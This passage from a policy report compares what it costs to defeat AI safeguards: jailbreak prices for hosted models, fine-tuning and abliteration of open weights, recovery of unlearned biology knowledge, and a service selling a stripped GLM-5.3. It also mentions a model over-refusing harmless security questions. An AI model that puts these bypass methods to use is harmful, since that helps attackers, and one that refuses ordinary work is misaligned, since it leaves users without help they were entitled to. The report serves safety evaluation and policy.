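Biological models are a simpler test of how long the effects of data filtering last, because the missing data is easy to define. Protein language models learn by predicting hidden parts of proteins' amino acid sequences. Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained such models, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Their strictest filter removed 4.8% of the data.

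Filtering was more effective in larger models. In one test, models predict how mutations change a protein, and their score is the rank correlation between their predictions and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. On viral proteins, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest without filtering, but only 0.071 higher when viral proteins were left out of the training data. On other proteins, the gain was about 0.23 either way.

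Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored nearly all of the lost ability. At the largest size, matching the unfiltered model's predictions of viral sequences took between $47 and $79 of computing, and by the same conversion a model with 650 million parameters needed about $15. In October 2026, AISI called the safeguard "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Each model had only one training run, and Maiwald and colleagues did not try other attacks, which might be even cheaper. They think the cost, which rises with model size, could become an obstacle for much larger models.

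GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* draws a similar conclusion about Evo 2, an open model of DNA. Its developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data, but fine-tuning on some of the missing sequences partly restored the lost ability. GovAI thinks filtering slows or deters people but does not stop them.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that restricting access to data could work where filtering alone does not. Their models learned little about a family of viruses from the proteins of other families, so anyone who wants to restore the ability needs data on that family. For proteins, however, most of that data is already public.

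## What removing refusals costs from outside and from inside

Almost all the prices so far are for someone who holds the weights. To judge whether they are low, we need to compare them with what it takes to get past refusals without the weights. FAR.AI has estimated this in dollars for hosted models, and the UK's AISI has measured it in hours of expert work.

### The price from a prompt box

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the July announcement of the study by Timm and colleagues, gives the cost of jailbreaking four hosted models. A universal jailbreak of xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested cost an estimated $58 to find, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one the same way would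 probably cost more than $14,000.

A simplified calculation shows what such figures mean. If an attacker tries candidate jailbreaks at random, then:

average cost of a universal jailbreak = cost of testing one candidate ÷ share of candidates that are universal

Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing a candidate jailbreak costs $5. If one candidate in ten is universal, finding a universal jailbreak costs $50 on average. If none of a thousand candidates is universal, the universal share is probably below 0.3%, because a share of 0.3% would produce a thousand failures in a row only about 5% of the time (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). The average cost is then probably above $5 ÷ 0.003, or about $1,700, but it could be $2,000 or $2 million. Another thousand failures would double the lower bound without any change in the model. A figure like "more than $14,000" therefore depends partly on how long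 the testers searched.

FAR.AI says its prices measure how hard an attack is to find with its own toolkit, and that nobody would pay these prices on a market. The prices leave out the work of building the toolkit, though many of its parts were easy to get. Some of the successful jailbreaks combined techniques that a person could find in public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes.

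A model without a known universal jailbreak can still comply with individual harmful requests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, on 7,826 harmful requests with four families of automated attack, and had three judge models vote on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Disguising a request's wording in a fixed way almost never worked, but attacks that kept revising the prompt in response to the model's answers sometimes did. The study concludes that more requests get through than overall averages suggest. Getting an answer to one harmful question may therefore cost far less than $14,000, but getting help throughout a long project requires an attack that keeps working.

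AISI measures how long its own experts take to jailbreak a model. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies compared two hosted models released six months apart. The team used a public attack it already knew to jailbreak the older one in about ten minutes, but needed more than seven hours for the newer one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort. AISI has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

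The seven hours apply only to the requests that developers work hardest to block. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Across the latest models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies calls hours a rough measure. The team has been practising for two years, so a newcomer would presumably take longer.

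Davies attributes the progress mostly to developers' targeted work on separate classifiers and extra training, and much less to models getting smarter. In a public competition that AISI ran with the company Grey Swan, models that scored higher on the science benchmark GPQA were only slightly harder to break. Developers of open-weight models therefore can't count on the next model resisting attacks just because it is more capable.

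### The price with the weights

Davies adds that AISI has seen much less progress where attackers can change the weights directly. Che and colleagues measured how much less work such attackers have to do. They ran prompt attacks and tampering attacks on versions of Llama 3 8B and counted how often each attack ran the model forwards and computed gradients (a backward pass). Every attack had to work on any question in the test.

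| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix search | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt suffix search | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| Another language model writes and revises the suffix | 1,920 | 0 |
| Suffix search without gradients | 630 | 0 |
| Optimised changes to input vectors or activations | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 |

On these figures, GCG needed at least 320 times as many forward passes as fine-tuning, but the counts are not quite comparable. GCG's figures come to 512 forward passes for each backward pass, which suggests that the paper counted every candidate suffix separately, while one fine-tuning pass handles up to 64 examples together. If each example were counted separately, sixteen fine-tuning steps with eight examples each would come to 128 passes, and the gap would shrink to about 40-fold. (The paper's list of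 settings also includes a few runs of 25 or 50 steps.) All of these runs take very little computing for a model of this size. The one handwritten prompt in the study took a person's time but no computing.

The attacks also differed in what they recovered. Che and colleagues mostly studied unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, in this case about hazardous biology. They applied eight unlearning methods and then tried to recover the knowledge. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, for the original model and four of the methods. The last column gives a score out of 10 for the quality of ordinary conversation.

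| Version of Llama 3 8B | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| ELM (trained to write as if ignorant of the subject) | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| RMU (disturbs activations on hazardous text) | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

The best of five prompt attacks raised the circuit-breaker model's score by only two points, while tampering raised it by 40, so someone testing only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Fine-tuning removed more than 30 points of protection from every method that left the model reasonably fluent, and Che and colleagues report that 16 steps were enough. TAR resisted much better, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

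In six of the eight cases, a single training step on 64 short passages raised accuracy by more than 25 points. The passages came from the set of biology papers that the unlearning was not supposed to affect, so the attacker did not need hazardous text. The knowledge must still have been in the weights, because one step on 64 passages can hardly teach a model a subject.

Tampering is a useful test even for models that users will reach only through prompts, because fine-tuning almost always did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues checked this with a private attack that AISI had designed and the defended models' developers could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of 65 models, all of which came from a single 8B model. A developer who fine-tunes a model and still can't get a dangerous answer therefore has some reason to think that unknown prompts will fail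 too, though the five exceptions show that this isn't guaranteed. Che and colleagues also note that Meta reportedly released Llama 2 and Llama 3 without testing them against tampering.

Removing a 70B model's refusals costs a few dollars, by abliteration or by fine-tuning. Doing the same to the largest open models costs more. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 753 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) puts the cost of removing its safeguards at about $1,200. If the cost of abliteration rose in proportion to size, the $5 estimate for a 70B model would become about $54 for GLM-5.3, so something else must also raise the cost, perhaps repeated trials or a more thorough method. Vonk's figure comes from a blog post and deserves some caution, but it suggests that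 costs for the largest models can be hundreds of times higher than those measured in 2024.

### Working out the margin

Take an attacker with a budget of $1,000, which is within reach of many individuals. The safeguard fails wherever the margin is below 1.

| Model | Access | Cost of defeating the safeguards | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 70B open-weight model from 2024 | Weights | $2.50–$5 | 0.0025–0.005 |
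| GLM-5.3 | Weights | about $1,200 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | Prompts | $58 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prompts | under $300 | under 0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompts | over $14,000 | over 14 |

Assuming an expert costs $100 an hour, AISI's ten minutes cost about $17, for a margin of 0.02, and its seven hours cost $700, for a margin of 0.7.

The table shows that a hosted model can be cheaper to break than an open one. Breaking Grok 4.5 through its prompt box cost about a twentieth of what Vonk reports for removing GLM-5.3's refusals. For the amateur with $1,000, the weakest hosted model was the easier target.

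An attacker with $1 million could easily afford every known price in the table. For the two strongest models, the $14,000 figure is only a lower bound. It gives a margin of at least 0.014, so the true cost could be above or below $1 million. FAR.AI's result is therefore informative about amateurs, but much less so about the well-funded adversary that OpenAI considered for gpt-oss.

The prices are also not like for like, for several reasons:

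- The models and years differ. The cheapest figures concern models from 2023 and 2024, while the hosted models date from 2026. None of the prices compares the same model from outside and from inside.
- The outside prices include more safeguards. FAR.AI counts refusal training, filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. A person who downloads weights usually faces only refusal training. The $14,000 is the price of all these layers together, and nobody has published the price of Fable 5's refusal training alone.
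- Success means different things. FAR.AI counted only reusable attacks that work on most requests in a dangerous domain. Studies of abliteration usually count answers to a general list of harmful requests, with more lenient judges.
- The attacker gets different things for the money. Five dollars buys answers from a model that is two years old, and a broken Fable 5 would be far more capable.
- An outside attack can stop working. The provider can patch the weakness or close the account, and the attacker has to pay again. An edit to the weights is paid for once.

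The closest thing to a direct comparison is Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In simulated tests, simple techniques for getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing model and chose both the tests and the techniques, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, the result points in the same direction as AISI's and FAR.AI's findings on investment in layered defences.

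### One stripped copy serves everyone

GLM-5.3's margin of 1.2 assumes that each attacker pays the full $1,200. If two people split the cost, each pays $600 and the margin falls to 0.6. In general:

price per attacker = cost of removing the refusals once ÷ number of people who use the result

Once somebody posts the edited weights, later users don't have to remove the refusals themselves. Hobbyists have already posted thousands of abliterated models. Users of a very large model still need the hardware to run it. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), that model needs at least 217 GB of memory, far more than a normal laptop has. Even that figure assumes heavy compression, to about 2.3 bits per parameter.

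A company can remove this obstacle too. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and Z.ai wanted to harden it first. Three days after the weights came out, a startup in Palo Alto launched a hosted service built on GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, as Wright (2026) reported for Gizmodo in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. In October, Wright reported that the startup had added a cheaper version.

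The startup says it used orthogonalisation, the kind of weight edit that Arditi and colleagues described, without changing the model's reasoning or coding abilities. Similar edits damaged the small reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, so the claim needs independent testing. The startup seems to be aiming at developers who dislike frequent refusals. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology.

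Customers of this service need neither the skill to edit a model nor the hardware to run one. But they again have only a prompt box on someone else's server. The operator can see what they ask, close their accounts and respond to police inquiries. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the service won't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. People who download a stripped model and run it privately face no such limits.

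Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the launch a "nightmare scenario" and expects a grey market of companies selling stripped versions of other developers' models. Wright found no US federal rule requiring developers to build in particular safeguards. The government's voluntary scheme for checking new models before release exempts open-source models.

### Whether refusal training leaves any margin

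The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the most pessimistic about refusals on downloaded models. It found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, might be more robust to jailbreak prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. But it added that this doesn't matter to someone who hosts the model, because they can get around an open-weight model's safeguards however well those resist prompts. Davies likewise says that attackers with the weights can remove any guardrails. Che and colleagues' results support this view, as do the cheap edits and fine-tuning runs in earlier experiments.

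Other evidence shows that refusals still offer some protection. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, models refused most requests that openly stated a harmful purpose, while the two models with their refusals removed complied with nearly everything. Refusals therefore stop many such requests from people who use a model without modifying it. Some releases also resist standard edits better than others, and reasoning models have become less capable when researchers edited them. Tamper-resistant training may slow attackers with little skill or computing power.

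Removing refusals takes real work for the first person who strips a model, but much less for anyone who finds a well-edited copy, such as the one of Qwen3.8 27B that outdid Young's own edits. How well refusal training deters attackers then depends on how many of them know that stripped copies exist and can run one or pay for access. Even without a stripped copy, a casual user may need little effort to get answers, since giving research as the reason for a request more than doubled compliance in the same pilot.

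These two views differ partly on which attacker to plan for. A developer worried about an impulsive teenager can reasonably value a refusal that a determined chemist would remove in an afternoon. For a weapon that could kill thousands, the determined attacker matters more. In that case, a safeguard that stops 99% of curious users may add little safety if the remaining 1% includes everyone capable of using the answer.

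A third group looks outside refusal training to explain the margin. FAR.AI attributes the resistance of the two strongest hosted models to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences, and says that other developers could copy these defences without a scientific breakthrough. Davies's account of classifiers fits this. Baptista and Chen, covering the launch of GLM-5.3 for Reuters, reported that Z.ai also added several layers, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. But a person who downloads the weights can leave out everything except the training.

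Keeping the weights secret also preserves the outer layers. Anthropic did not publicly release Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. It gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues say those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This strategy fails if somebody steals the weights, because every attack in this report would work on the stolen copy.

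Keeping a model's weights closed also gives only temporary protection. AISI found that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The weights of GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, according to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second test, it took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. If the gap stays this short, any extra protection from keeping a model closed will last less than a year before a similar ability is available in an open model with removable safeguards.

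The remaining option is to leave dangerous knowledge out of training, which works better for biology than for hacking because hacking is harder to separate from general ability. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's coding and agent skills by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and KIberblick quotes the company as calling the model's hacking ability "emergent" and saying it developed faster than expected. A developer who wants a model that can write and repair complicated software probably can't filter out most of what the model needs to attack that software.

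### The case for releasing the weights anyway

Someone can accept that refusal training gives a downloaded model almost no margin and still favour open release. The argument turns on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what people could already do:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

If an attacker can get equivalent help from a search engine, another open model or a hosted model whose refusals can be defeated for $58, removing the new model's refusals gives them little extra help. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it released gpt-oss. A full accounting would also subtract the harm that defenders prevent with the model.

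According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few makers of closed models should not control those tools. Fasano and colleagues concede that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems, but conclude that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. When Li and colleagues asked Gemma 4 31B to repair software flaws, they found that refusals hinder defenders too.

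According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, and that this weakens the case for banning open models. This evidence is relevant because a warning should lose credibility the longer it fails to come true.

A month is a short time, however, and attacks are harder to connect to downloaded models than to hosted ones. The provider of a hosted model can search its logs and report misuse, but nobody keeps such logs for a model that runs on an attacker's own machine, and the victim of a break-in usually sees only the result. A lack of public reports is therefore weaker evidence that an open-weight model hasn't been misused than it would be for a hosted one.

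The comparison with other available models also has problems. Grok 4.5 was cheap to jailbreak in July, but xAI can patch it. FAR.AI did not test GLM-5.3. A cheap jailbreak of Grok is a substitute only if Grok is about as good at the task. Each release also adds to the models already available when the next developer makes the same comparison, so the small steps that worried Wallace and colleagues could add up.

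Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations draws a narrower policy conclusion from the hosted service built on GLM-5.3. He objects that American companies are "commercializing access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation", and that American technology helps to develop and run the models. A rule aimed at such companies would leave the weights public, but it could make the stripped model harder to use for people who lack the hardware to run it.
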